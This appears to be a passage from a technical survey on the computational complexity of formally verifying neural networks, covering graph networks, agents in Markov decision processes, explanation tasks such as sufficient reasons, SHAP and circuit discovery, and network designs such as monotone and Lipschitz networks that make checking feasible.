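Graph neural networks also accept inputs of unlimited size, because a graph can have any number of nodes. Each layer updates a node's vector using the sum of its neighbours' vectors. A specification might require that every power plant the network classifies as essential has at least three substations. Sälzer and Lange (2022) prove in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* that reachability is undecidable for ReLU networks that classify whole graphs by adding up the vectors of all nodes. It is decidable for networks that classify a single node, if the number of neighbours each node can have is limited. After k layers, the result depends only on nodes at most k steps away, and these can be connected in only finitely many ways.

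If nodes can have any number of neighbours, the complexity of satisfiability depends on the activation function. *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reproduces results for networks that use only sums over neighbours, from Benedikt, Lu and Tan's *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations* (2024). Satisfiability for these networks is PSPACE-complete if the activation cannot exceed 1. With ordinary ReLU, it is NEXP-complete on directed graphs and undecidable on undirected ones. Fixed precision also makes the problem decidable in this case. It is then PSPACE-complete for networks without a sum over all nodes (*Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete*, 2025) and NEXP-complete for networks with one (Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues, *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable*, 2025). If the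 verifier searches only for counterexamples up to a given number of nodes, the problem is NP-complete.

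## How hard is it to check an agent that acts over time?

An agent's actions change the situation it faces next, so whether it causes a disaster depends on its environment as well as its own program. The environment usually involves chance, so a specification may allow a small probability of disaster.

Checking an agent that acts over time is easily confused with planning. *Checking* means determining whether a given policy (a rule for choosing actions) keeps the chance of disaster below some threshold, while *planning* means determining whether such a policy exists. A verifier normally has to check a policy, but most well-known hardness results are about planning, which can be much harder.

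### Decision processes and policies

The standard model is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). It has finite sets of states and actions. For each state and action, a table gives a reward and the probability of each possible next state. In a *partially observable* MDP (POMDP), the agent sees only an observation whose probability depends on the state, and its policy can use all the observations so far.

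The goal in these models is usually to maximise the expected total reward, but they can also represent disasters. If entering a disaster state carries a penalty of 1 and nothing else has a reward, the expected penalty is the probability of disaster.

Suppose a delivery robot has to pass a staircase to reach its goal. When it moves forward from the start, it has a 90% chance of reaching the goal and a 10% chance of ending up at the edge of the stairs. At the edge, it can press on, with an 80% chance of reaching the goal and a 20% chance of falling, or back up, with a 90% chance of returning to the start and a 10% chance of falling.

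### Checking a given policy

Once we fix the policy, the agent has no choices left and the MDP becomes a *Markov chain*, in which each state has fixed probabilities for the next one. For the policy that always backs up, let s and e be the chances of an eventual fall from the start and from the edge. Then

s = 0.1e and e = 0.1 + 0.9s,

which gives e ≈ 11% and s ≈ 1.1%. For the policy that presses on, the chance of a fall from the start is 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. With a threshold of 1.5%, the policy that presses on fails the check, although a safe policy exists.

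In general, there is one linear equation per state, after we set the chance of disaster to 0 for every state that cannot lead to it. We can solve these equations in polynomial time. The same method works for a POMDP if the policy has finite memory, because each combination of an environment state and a memory state is one state of the chain. An environment with 1,000 states and a policy with 50 memory states give 50,000 equations.

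This is fast only if the model lists its states one by one. A model with thirty on-off switches has a short description but about a billion states. Even when nothing is chosen or random, deciding whether such a system ever reaches a disastrous state is PSPACE-hard, as is deciding whether a program with limited memory halts. Very compact descriptions can also make it provably impossible to compute the best policy in polynomial time, according to *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*.

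A policy can also be a small circuit that reads the whole history of observations, which gives it exponentially many memory states. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that computing the expected reward of a small policy over a limited number of steps is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE. A PP problem is to decide whether more than half of all possible sequences of coin flips lead to "yes". Finding the best small policy is complete for NP^PP, which roughly means guessing a policy and then solving a PP problem to evaluate it.

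### Planning with a limited number of steps

The table gives the complexity of deciding whether a good enough policy exists, for models that list their states. "Limited" means that there are fewer steps than states.

| Setting | Complexity | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent that sees the state | P-complete | The past does not matter, so one choice per state and time is enough |
| One agent with partial observations, limited steps | PSPACE-complete | There are exponentially many histories, but the planner can explore them one at a time |
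| A team with separate observations, limited steps | NEXP-complete | The planner has to choose actions for all histories together |
| One agent with partial observations, unlimited steps | Undecidable | Probabilities can store an unlimited amount of information |

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved the results for a single agent with a limited number of steps. For an MDP, the planner works backwards, finding the best action in each state with one step left, then using those results to find the best action with two steps left, and so on. When the number of steps is unlimited, linear programming also solves the problem in polynomial time.

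In a POMDP the past matters because it carries information about the hidden state. We can draw a policy as a tree, with an action at each node and a branch for each observation that might follow. With two possible observations at each step, a policy for five steps has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 nodes. With two possible actions at each node, there are 2³¹ policies, or about two billion. For ten steps there are 2¹⁰²³, or about 10³⁰⁸.

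The planner does not have to try them all, because the best action after one history does not depend on what the agent would do after a different one. It can follow one sequence of actions and observations to the end, go back to the last branching point, and store only the current branch and the best results so far. For ten steps there are 2¹⁹ sequences, or about half a million. The number of sequences still grows exponentially with the number of steps, but the memory needed grows only polynomially.

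The problem is also PSPACE-hard, because solving it would let us decide whether statements like "for every x there is a y such that (x or y) and (not x or not y)" are true, where x and y are true or false. Deciding this is PSPACE-complete if the number of variables can grow. To turn the example into a POMDP, we have the environment secretly pick one of the two clauses. It then picks x at random and shows it to the agent, the agent picks y, and the agent gets a penalty if the secret clause is false. Since the agent doesn't know which clause was picked, it can be certain of avoiding the penalty only if it makes both true for every x. In this case it can, by choosing y to be the opposite of x. In general, a policy with no risk of a penalty exists exactly when the statement is true.

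### Unlimited steps

If the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether some policy succeeds with probability above a given threshold. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved this, and similar results for other measures of reward, in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*.

A *probabilistic automaton* reads a string and moves to a random next state after each letter, with probabilities that depend on the letter and the current state. It is undecidable whether some string brings a given automaton to an accepting state with probability above a given threshold. To turn this into a planning problem, we let the agent's actions be the letters plus an extra action, "stop", and give the agent no useful observations. A policy is then a string, and it succeeds if the automaton is in an accepting state when the agent stops.

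A system with finitely many states can cause undecidability because the probabilities of those states can have any number of digits. For example, an automaton might have two states, "accept" and "reject". When it reads 0, it keeps its state with probability 1/4, goes to "accept" with probability 1/4 and goes to "reject" with probability 1/2. When it reads 1, it keeps its state with probability 1/4 and goes to "accept" with probability 3/4. If the probability of "accept" was q before the letter, it becomes q/4 + 1/4 after a 0 and q/4 + 3/4 after a 1. The looped networks use the same formula to push a bit onto a stack.

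One way to complete the proof uses Post's correspondence problem, an undecidable puzzle about pairs of strings. The task is to choose a sequence of pairs from a given list, with repeats allowed, so that joining the left-hand strings gives the same result as joining the right-hand strings. If the list is (1, 101), (10, 00) and (011, 11), taking the first, third, second and third pairs works, because both sides give 101110011.

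We build an automaton whose letters are the pairs. It flips a coin at the start to decide which side to store. If it stores the left side, it ends in "accept" with some probability a. If it stores the right side, it ends in "accept" with probability b, but we swap the two outcomes. The overall probability of acceptance is f = a/2 + (1 − b)/2, which is exactly 1/2 if the two sides are equal and some other number if they are not. Now run two independent copies, and count the run as a success if the first accepts and the second rejects. The probability of success is f(1 − f), which is never more than 1/4 and equals 1/4 only if f = 1/2. So some non-empty string succeeds with probability at least 1/4 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. (Replacing "at least" by "more than" takes a more careful construction.)

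Like the proof for looped networks, this one relies on exact numbers. After 30 more letters of this kind, flipping one stored bit changes the probability by less than 10⁻¹⁷, which no experiment could detect.

### What makes planning decidable again

The problem becomes decidable if we limit the policy's memory to a specific number of states. Suppose there are three memory states, two observations and two actions. For each of the six combinations of memory state and observation, a deterministic policy specifies one of two actions and one of three next memory states. That makes 6⁶ = 46,656 policies, and we can check each by solving a Markov chain. Requiring only that the memory be finite isn't enough. In the reduction from automata, every policy is a finite string and so needs only finite memory, but no algorithm can compute in advance how much.

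Planning is also decidable if the specification allows no risk. The exact probabilities then don't matter, and the planner only has to track which states are possible. The number of sets of possible states is finite, about a billion for 30 states. The planner first removes every set that contains a disaster. It then removes every set from which no action is sure to avoid the removed sets, and repeats this step until nothing changes. A safe policy exists exactly when the starting set remains. One reason *Complexity of Conditional Planning under Partial Observability* studies plans of this kind, which never leave the desired states, is that expected rewards lead to undecidability.

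*Discounting* helps only with approximate answers. It multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ, where γ is a number below 1, so that later rewards count for less. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, those from step T onwards add at most γᵀ/(1 − γ) in total. With γ = 0.99, this is below 0.01 once T reaches 917, so a planner can ignore every step from then on and still get within 0.01 of the best value. But Madani, Hanks and Condon showed that whether the best value exceeds an exact threshold is still undecidable, because the value may lie arbitrarily close to the threshold.

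Discounting can also be a poor way to express safety. With γ = 0.99, a disaster at step 1,000 counts for less than 1/20,000 as much as the same disaster at the start.

### Teams of agents

In a *decentralised* POMDP, several agents share one reward, but each must act only on its own observations. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proves that planning for any fixed number of agents, two or more, is NEXP-complete when the number of steps is limited. One agent's best action depends on what the others will do, which depends on observations it can't see, so the planner can't work out actions for one history at a time. It can guess a complete policy for every agent, which takes exponential space to write down, and then evaluate those policies together.

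The hardness proof uses the tiling puzzle for a large square grid. The environment picks two positions at random and reveals one to each agent, bit by bit. Each agent then names a tile. The agents receive a penalty if they name different tiles for the same position, tiles that don't match for neighbouring positions, or the wrong tile for the top-left corner. Neither agent knows the other's position, so they can be certain of avoiding the penalty only if both answer from the same correct tiling of the whole grid. For a grid of 1,024 by 1,024, revealing both positions takes only 40 steps, but the policy must contain more than a million tiles. The environment stays small because it records only how the two positions are related.

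Planning for a team is NEXP-complete and therefore provably intractable. Nobody has proved that planning is intractable for a single agent with partial observations and a limited number of steps.

Communication can remove the extra difficulty if it makes all observations public, because the problem then becomes a centralised one (*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, 2026). But the option to communicate is not enough alone in general. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that adding it did not change the worst-case complexity of any class of problems they considered. They also identified restricted classes that polynomial-time algorithms can solve, including some in which the agents pursue a goal without affecting each other's movements or observations.

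Checking a given team of agents is easier than planning for a team. If every agent has a finite memory, the whole system is again a Markov chain, but each added agent multiplies the number of states. Ten agents with ten memory states each have 10¹⁰ combinations of memory states, not counting the states of the environment.

### Agents with neural policies

A neural policy usually acts on real numbers, such as positions and speeds, so a verifier can't list every state. Many researchers replace probabilities with a set of possible next states and require the agent to be safe in all of them.

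In *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018) studied ReLU networks in deterministic, piecewise-linear environments. Deciding whether such a system can be in a forbidden state after a fixed number of steps is NP-complete, as it is for looped networks when the step limit is written in unary. They tested a network trained to keep a pendulum upright. For a pendulum leaning and moving to the left, their tool found a case where the network pushed it further left, and it proved that the corresponding failure on the right was impossible. Checking whether the pendulum came close to upright took 0.06 seconds for one step and between 77 and 150 seconds for eight. The pendulum model used small networks to approximate the sine and cosine functions, so these results don't strictly apply to the original pendulum.

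*Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) allows each action to have several possible outcomes. Deciding whether the system stays safe for a given number of steps is then co-NP-complete. If specifications can alternate between "for every outcome" and "for some outcome", as in the statement about x and y above, the problem becomes PSPACE-hard, and the best known upper bound is co-NEXP, the class of problems whose negation is in NEXP.

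In one experiment, an agent crossed a frozen lake with two holes, where each move could slip in three directions. The verifier proved that the agent avoided the holes for ten steps. The proof took about 10 seconds for eight steps, 33 for nine and 111 for ten. The time roughly tripled with each added step, as did the number of possible paths.

With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, as it is for the looped controllers above. The 2021 proof stores a tape in the digits of a number and uses a ReLU network to round numbers down. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, object that a ReLU network cannot do this, because its output is continuous and rounding down is not. They are right about arbitrary numbers, but the flaw looks repairable. The tape uses only the digits 0, 1 and 2 in base 10, which leaves gaps between its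 codes, as in base 4, and the network's output can change gradually within those gaps. Their own proof avoids the issue by using a recurrent network.

Hosseini and colleagues also show that some systems can still be verified over unlimited time. One method is to find an *invariant*, a set of safe states that the system starts in and never leaves, as in the busy beaver proof. They used it to check recurrent networks that balance a pole on a moving cart. For one network, the verifier proved in 5 to 12 seconds that the pole would stay within each of four angle limits forever. For another, two of the four checks timed out after 10,000 seconds. The method also works for teams of agents, but in tests with two and four agents the running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

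### Memory and teamwork in neural policies

A recurrent policy's action depends on its hidden state, so the verifier needs to know which hidden states can occur in each situation. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) reports that a policy on a 4 × 4 grid chose an action leading to a collision in about 1.4% of the hidden states that could occur. Sampling hidden states without checking whether they could occur raised the figure to 24%.

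They prove that measuring the exact share is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem. An exact method took 223 seconds on the 4 × 4 grid and 1,051 seconds on an 8 × 8 grid, and did not finish within 45 minutes on a 16 × 16 grid. Their sampling method took a fraction of a second on all three, but it relies on a classifier trained on the policy's experience to identify which hidden states can occur.

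To check a team of agents, Marzari and Marchesini check each agent separately and count a violation if any agent can misbehave. This can miss failures that only a combination of actions causes. For example, two robots might each be right to enter an empty doorway, but collide if both enter at once. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) say it is an open question when checking individual agents is enough to guarantee that the team is safe. They also find that the most mature tools check only one decision at a time, and that there are no standard benchmarks for checks over many steps.

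Another approach is to verify a simpler copy of the policy. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) trains decision trees to imitate a team of neural networks that exchange messages, then verifies the trees. In random tests, the original networks' results differed from the verified results by less than 0.6 percentage points. The proof covers only the trees, so the evidence that the networks are safe still comes from testing.

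## How hard is it to explain what a network does?

People often explain a network's decision by listing a few input features that they say were enough to determine it. This means that no change to the other features would change the decision, so proving it is a verification problem. Finding the shortest such explanation is, as far as anyone knows, harder than checking whether a network is safe.

### Four ways to explain one decision

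Suppose a network approves a loan if the applicant has both a job and savings, or has no debts. The inputs j, s and d are 1 if the applicant has a job, savings and debts, respectively, and 0 otherwise. Two ReLU units are enough to compute this rule. The first computes a = max(0, j + s − 1), the second computes b = max(0, d − a), and the network outputs 1 − b, where 1 means approval. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) uses the same logical rule as an example.

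The network approves an applicant with a job, savings and no debts. We can explain this in several ways:

- A *sufficient reason* is a set of features whose values guarantee the decision, whatever the others are. "No debts" is one, and "job and savings" is another. "Job" is not, because the network rejects an applicant with a job, debts and no savings.
- A *minimum sufficient reason* is one with the fewest features, here "no debts".
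- A *counterfactual explanation* is the smallest change that flips the decision. No single change does so here, but taking on debts and losing the job does.
- A *Shapley attribution* divides the credit among the features. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally likely, the chance of approval is 5/8 before we know anything. We then reveal the features one at a time and credit each with the change it makes. In the order job, savings, debts, the chance goes from 5/8 to 3/4 to 1 and stays there, so the job gets 1/8, the savings get 1/4 and the lack of debts gets nothing. Averaged over all six orders, the job and the savings get 1/12 each and the lack of debts gets 5/24.

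Checking a sufficient reason is a reachability problem. The input region fixes the features in the reason and leaves the rest free, and the output region contains the opposite decision. Finding a counterfactual is a robustness query that measures distance by the number of changed features.

### Trees, linear models and networks

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) classified these tasks for models with yes-or-no features. It compared ReLU networks with linear models, which add up weights and answer "yes" if the total reaches a threshold, and with a kind of decision diagram that generalises decision trees.

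| Task | Decision diagram | Linear model | ReLU network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find the smallest change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Check a sufficient reason | P | P | co-NP-complete |
| Find a minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Count the inputs that get "yes" when some features are fixed | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A linear model is easy to explain because each feature's contribution is known. The loan rule is linear, with weight 1 for a job, 1 for savings, 2 for having no debts, and a threshold of 2. To find a minimum sufficient reason, we keep the largest contributions until they guarantee the decision. Here, having no debts is enough because it contributes 2. To find the smallest change that reverses the decision, we remove the largest contributions first. The applicant's total falls from 4 to 2, which still passes, and then to 1, which fails.

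In a decision tree, we can check whether a set of feature values is a sufficient reason for the answer by deleting the branches that contradict it and seeing whether all the remaining leaves agree. We can find the smallest change that reverses the answer by working upwards from the leaves and recording how few features have to change. But finding a minimum sufficient reason means choosing among the 2ⁿ subsets of n features, and this is NP-complete even for ordinary trees.

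Networks can encode any logical formula, which makes all four tasks hard. Counting is also hard for linear models because it includes the knapsack problem of counting how many selections of items stay under a weight limit. An efficient algorithm can approximate the count for linear models, but under standard assumptions no efficient algorithm can do so for networks.

These results mostly support the common belief that trees and linear models are easier to explain than networks. Linear models are strictly easier than networks on every task except exact counting, and decision diagrams are strictly easier on every task. Neither linear models nor decision diagrams are easier than the other overall. The comparison measures only the time needed to compute an explanation, and Barceló and colleagues do not claim that it shows whether a person would understand the model.

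They also found some evidence that depth matters. If the parameter is the number of allowed changes and weights have few digits, finding the smallest change is strictly easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36, assuming that a certain hierarchy of parameterised classes does not collapse.

### Why minimum reasons are one level harder

If a small change to an input can flip a network's decision, the changed input is a short certificate of that fact. If a sufficient reason with at most five features exists, the natural certificate is the set of those features. But checking this certificate means proving that the decision stays the same for all values of the other features, which is co-NP-complete.

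The claim therefore has the form "there is a set of features such that, for all values of the other features, the decision is the same". A robustness query needs only one of these parts, "there is" or "for all". Problems with the two-part form make up the class Σ₂ᴾ, which contains both NP and co-NP. The limit is still conditional, because Σ₂ᴾ would equal P if P equalled NP. For decision trees, the "for all" part is easy to check, so the problem is in NP.

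Finding a minimum reason would be hard even with an instant, perfect verifier. Thirty features have about a billion subsets, and under standard assumptions no method can always find one with a polynomial number of verifier queries.

A greedy method needs only one query per feature. It starts with all the features and drops each one if the verifier proves that the rest still suffice. The result is *subset-minimal*, meaning that we can't drop any more features, but it may not be the smallest. In the loan example, the method returns "no debts" if it tries to drop the job first, but "job and savings" if it tries to drop the debts first.

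### Reasons that hold with high probability

Finding a small set of features is probably harder if the set only has to preserve the decision with, say, 95% probability when the other features are random. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that deciding whether a small enough set of this kind exists is NP^PP-complete, like finding the best small policy for an agent. This class contains Σ₂ᴾ and is probably larger. The difficulty arises because checking a 95% claim exactly requires counting the inputs that preserve the decision, whereas a single counterexample is enough to refute a 100% claim.

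Sampling avoids most of the difficulty of checking a set. With 10,000 random completions, the estimated probability is usually within one percentage point of the true one. A verifier can therefore check any given set quickly if it only has to accept sets above 95% and reject sets below 90%, and may give either answer in between.

Choosing the set remains hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^0.9 of the smallest, where d is the number of features, and the same holds for any exponent below 1. For 10,000 features, d^0.9 is about 4,000, while returning all the features is off by a factor of at most 10,000. The problem is easier for decision trees. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) shows that, under a relaxed definition, a subset-minimal set for a tree can be found in polynomial time.

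### Shapley values

Many developers explain models with SHAP, a method based on Shapley attributions. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved that if the features are independent, computing exact SHAP values is as hard as computing the model's average output. The average is easy to work out from the SHAP values, because they always add up to the model's output minus its average, as they do for the loan (3/8 = 1 − 5/8). To get the SHAP values from averages, the researchers compute the average under several altered distributions and solve a system of linear equations.

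The average is easy to compute for linear regression and decision trees. It is #P-hard for networks with sigmoid units and even for logistic regression, which is just a linear model followed by a sigmoid.

It also fails when features depend on each other. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that SHAP values can then be NP-hard to compute for a model that returns one of its inputs. The difficulty comes entirely from the data, since computing the values requires inferring what the known features imply about the unknown ones.

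Other versions of SHAP ignore these dependencies. *Interventional* SHAP draws the unknown features independently of the known ones, and *baseline* SHAP replaces them with fixed reference values. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) proves that both take polynomial time for decision trees, linear regression and groups of trees whose outputs are added together, even for some distributions with dependent features. Popular SHAP programs typically compute the interventional version, so the hardness of the original version matters less for trees than it may seem.

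If the trees vote on a category instead, the problem becomes hard. A majority vote is not a sum, so its attributions can't be found by adding up the attributions for each tree. For neural networks, even baseline SHAP is hard. Computing the value of one set of known features takes a single run of the network, but n features have 2ⁿ sets.

A verifier can still bound the exact values. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) does this for neural networks with the techniques that verifiers use to bound a network's output. It presents the method as a first step towards exact computation and a way to test faster estimators.

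### Explaining all decisions at once

A *global* sufficient reason is a set of features that determines the decision for every input. In the loan example it contains all three features, since each matters for some applicant. If the form also included a postcode that had no effect on the network's decisions, the set would leave it out. A bank could use such a set to prove that a network's decisions never depend on an applicant's gender.

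In *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024), the comparison between models changes when the explanation has to cover all inputs:

| Finding a minimum sufficient reason | For one decision | For all decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision diagram | NP-complete | P |
| Linear model | P | co-NP-complete |
| ReLU network | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | co-NP-complete |

The global problem is easier for networks and decision diagrams because only one subset-minimal global reason exists, whereas a single decision can have exponentially many subset-minimal reasons. The global reason consists of the features that can flip the decision on their own for at least one input. We can therefore test each feature separately, so a network with n features needs only n verifier queries, although each query has to compare two copies of the network over all inputs.

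Linear models are harder to explain because a feature's weight does not show whether the feature can ever change the answer. Suppose a model adds 5, 7, 11 and 1 for whichever of four features are present, and answers "yes" if the total is at least 17. The last feature can change the answer only if some of the other weights add up to exactly 16, as 5 and 11 do. With a threshold of 15, they would have to add up to 14, which is impossible, so the last feature never matters. With many large weights, checking whether some of them add up to a given number is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

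### Finding a circuit inside a network

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to explain a network by its internal parts. They often look for a *circuit*, a small set of units that accounts for some behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) classifies many versions of this search. A circuit is *sufficient* if it gives the same output as the whole network after we remove all other units.

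| Task | For one input | For all inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find a sufficient circuit of limited size | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Find a few units whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Check that removing up to k units from a given group changes nothing | co-NP-complete | co-NP-hard |
| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | P | unknown |

Covering all inputs instead of just one makes the problem harder for circuits but not for features. Checking a circuit on one input takes a single run, but a claim about features involves many inputs even when it explains only one decision.

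Finding a small sufficient circuit remains hard even if the network has small weights and few layers, inputs and outputs, and the circuit is small. The problem is W[1]-hard with all of these quantities as parameters, so it is probably not fixed-parameter tractable. Finding a circuit of nearly the smallest size is also hard. Adolfi and colleagues use the same techniques to show that finding a minimum sufficient reason is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer.

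Some versions of the problem are feasible. If the group in the third row contains 20 units, it has about a million subsets, and we can test each on one input with a single run. We can also easily find units that respond strongly to every example in one set and to none in another.

A *quasi-minimal* circuit is a sufficient circuit with at least one unit that we know is necessary. To find one, we can remove units from the network one at a time until the output changes, then restore the last one removed. The result may still contain many unnecessary units. A widely used automated method works similarly, removing components whose removal has little effect, and Adolfi and colleagues argue that it finds quasi-minimal circuits rather than minimal ones.

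They also suggest that the difference in difficulty between one input and all inputs partly explains why some published circuits match a network on the tested examples but not elsewhere. This is plausible, but a worst-case theorem can't establish it, because trained networks might have structure that makes circuits easier to find. They think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise.

### Explanations with proofs

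Restricting the network can make minimum sufficient reasons much easier to find. A *neural additive model* passes each feature through its own small network and adds up the results. Suppose the total score is 3 and a negative score would flip the decision. A verifier finds that changing each of the four features could lower the score by at most 0.5, 1, 1.2 and 4, respectively. Together, the first three can lower it by only 2.7, so the fourth feature is a sufficient reason by itself. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear number of verifier queries is enough to find a minimum sufficient reason for such models.

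Purely additive models can't represent interactions between features, which often makes them less accurate. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies models that also contain small networks for groups of features, and proves that finding a minimum sufficient reason is Σ₂ᴾ-hard again, even if group size is capped at some constant. Such models can represent any rule of the form "yes if at least one of these short combinations is present", and these rules are already hard to explain. The proof does not establish how small the constant can be, so the problem might still be easy when groups are limited to pairs.

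Two approaches bring the number of rounds of queries back to linear. One requires the features to fall into small clusters that do not interact with each other, so that the method can treat each cluster as a single feature. The other uses a stricter definition of sufficiency, in which each small network may assume a different value for the same free feature. Any reason that passes this test is valid, but a smaller one may exist.

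Refaeli and colleagues tested both on nine datasets with models that combine features in pairs. With separate clusters, their method found smaller reasons on average than two greedy methods on all nine, and was the fastest on seven. These are some of the averages, compared with the better greedy method:

| Dataset | Features in the reason | Greedy | Time | Greedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
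| German Credit | 31% | 55% | 216 s | 1,620 s |
| HELOC (home loans) | 21% | 55% | 710 s | 2,991 s |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 20% | 24% | 40 s | 168 s |
| California Housing | 15.7% | 15.8% | 50 s | 10 s |

The stricter definition gave the fastest results on eight datasets but the smallest reasons on only four. Larger groups of features are also harder to handle. On a bike rental dataset, accuracy rose from 91.6% with pairs to 93.0% with groups of four, but the method no longer solved every case.

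In these experiments, the free features could move at most 0.1 from the original input, so the reasons are proved sufficient only for small changes. The method also depends on verifiers, which can't yet handle state-of-the-art networks. A developer can fit one of these additive models to the interactions found in an ordinary network, but the proofs then apply to the fitted model, not the original network.

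## How do restrictions and approximation make checking possible?

The limits described so far apply to verifiers that are sound and complete, always finish, and handle every system in some broad class. Checking often becomes feasible if we give up one of these requirements. A developer can restrict the system, a verifier can return "don't know" for some safe systems, or the system's supplier can find the proof.

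A very small network is enough to compare the methods. Writing ReLU(z) for max(0, z), let

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

where x lies between −1 and 1. The claim to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5. It is true, because y is just the distance between x and 0, which is at most 1. (This is the sensor network from the first section, with x as the difference between the readings.)

### Limiting memory, time or the language

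Limiting a system's memory leaves a verifier with finitely many states to search, although often far too many. Limiting the running time also helps, whether the limit applies to the system or only to the check. A proof about the first 1,000 steps covers everything a controller will do if the controller shuts itself down at that point, but it leaves later steps unchecked if the controller keeps running. When only the check is limited, engineers call it bounded model checking and use it mainly to find errors.

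A developer can also choose a programming language in which every program halts, such as one where the number of times each loop repeats is fixed when the loop starts. Running a program then answers any question about its output on a single input. But whether the program returns DELETE on at least one input is still undecidable in general, because it can use its input as a time limit for simulating another program.

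No such language can express every program that halts. For example, it cannot express its own interpreter, a program I that takes the text of a program p and an input x and returns p's output on x. If it could, we could also write d(p) = I(p, p) + 1 in it. Given its own text as input, d would return I(d, d) + 1, which is one more than its own output. In an ordinary language, this is not a contradiction because d can loop forever, but here d has to halt.

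In practice, this restriction barely limits what we can compute. If we know that a program takes at most 2ⁿ steps, we can rewrite it as a loop that simulates 2ⁿ steps, and the same works for far larger bounds. But the programmer has to know a bound in advance, which is inconvenient. A server that should run indefinitely needs a different rule, such as a requirement to answer each request in finite time.

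### Networks built to have a property

Some network designs guarantee a property whatever weights the training produces.

A network is *monotone* if raising an input never lowers the output. A lender might want this for a credit score that depends on income and savings. A ReLU network is monotone if none of its weights are negative, because ReLU never decreases as its input rises. We can find a monotone network's largest output over a box of inputs by running it once, at the corner where every input is highest. For networks in general, finding this maximum is NP-hard.

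However, *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) explains that this simple design can produce only convex functions, whose slope never falls, so it cannot represent a score that rises quickly at low incomes and then levels off. Other designs avoid this limit. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) proves that ReLU networks with at least four layers and no positive weights can approximate any monotone function. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) proves a similar result for a design that combines small monotone networks by taking maxima and a minimum. But no monotone network can compute our example, because y falls and then rises.

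Other designs limit a network's Lipschitz constant, which is the most the network can magnify a change in its input. Computing the exact constant is hard, but multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives an upper bound. In the example, the first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), which stretches distances by a factor of √2. Adding the two outputs can stretch them by √2 again, so the bound is 2. Since y is 0 at x = 0, this bound proves only that y ≤ 2. The true constant, 1, would be enough to prove the claim.

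*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of networks that avoid this loss by using only layers that never stretch distances. For example, a layer's weights can form an orthogonal matrix, which only rotates and reflects its input. A single run of such a network shows how robust its answer is. If the two highest scores are 2.0 and 1.3, no change to the input smaller than 0.7/√2, or about 0.49, can alter the label. The gap is divided by √2 because a change can lower one score while raising the other.

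Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled this approach up to two billion parameters. Some of their units output the absolute value of their input, which never stretches distances. One such unit computes our example with a constant of 1, so the claim follows immediately. Their results show how much accuracy the restriction costs:

| Benchmark | Correct | Correct and provably robust |
| --- | --- | --- |
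| CIFAR-10 (small images, 10 categories) | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 categories) | 57.0% | 41.2% |

Ordinary networks exceed 95% on CIFAR-10 and have exceeded 80% on ImageNet for years, so the loss of accuracy is now small on CIFAR-10, the easier benchmark, but still large on ImageNet. The guarantee covers changes of total size 36/255. That is enough to change one colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 levels, or every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by about two thirds of a level. For changes three times as large, the robust share on CIFAR-10 falls to 55.8%. Larger networks do better. On a 400-category version of ImageNet, making the layers four times as wide raised accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7%.

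This approach does not yet work well for language models. Attention multiplies parts of the input by each other, so no constant limits how much it can magnify a change. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks. They also point out that a certificate proves only that an answer is stable, so a network that is confidently wrong about an image provably gives the same wrong answer for all nearby images.

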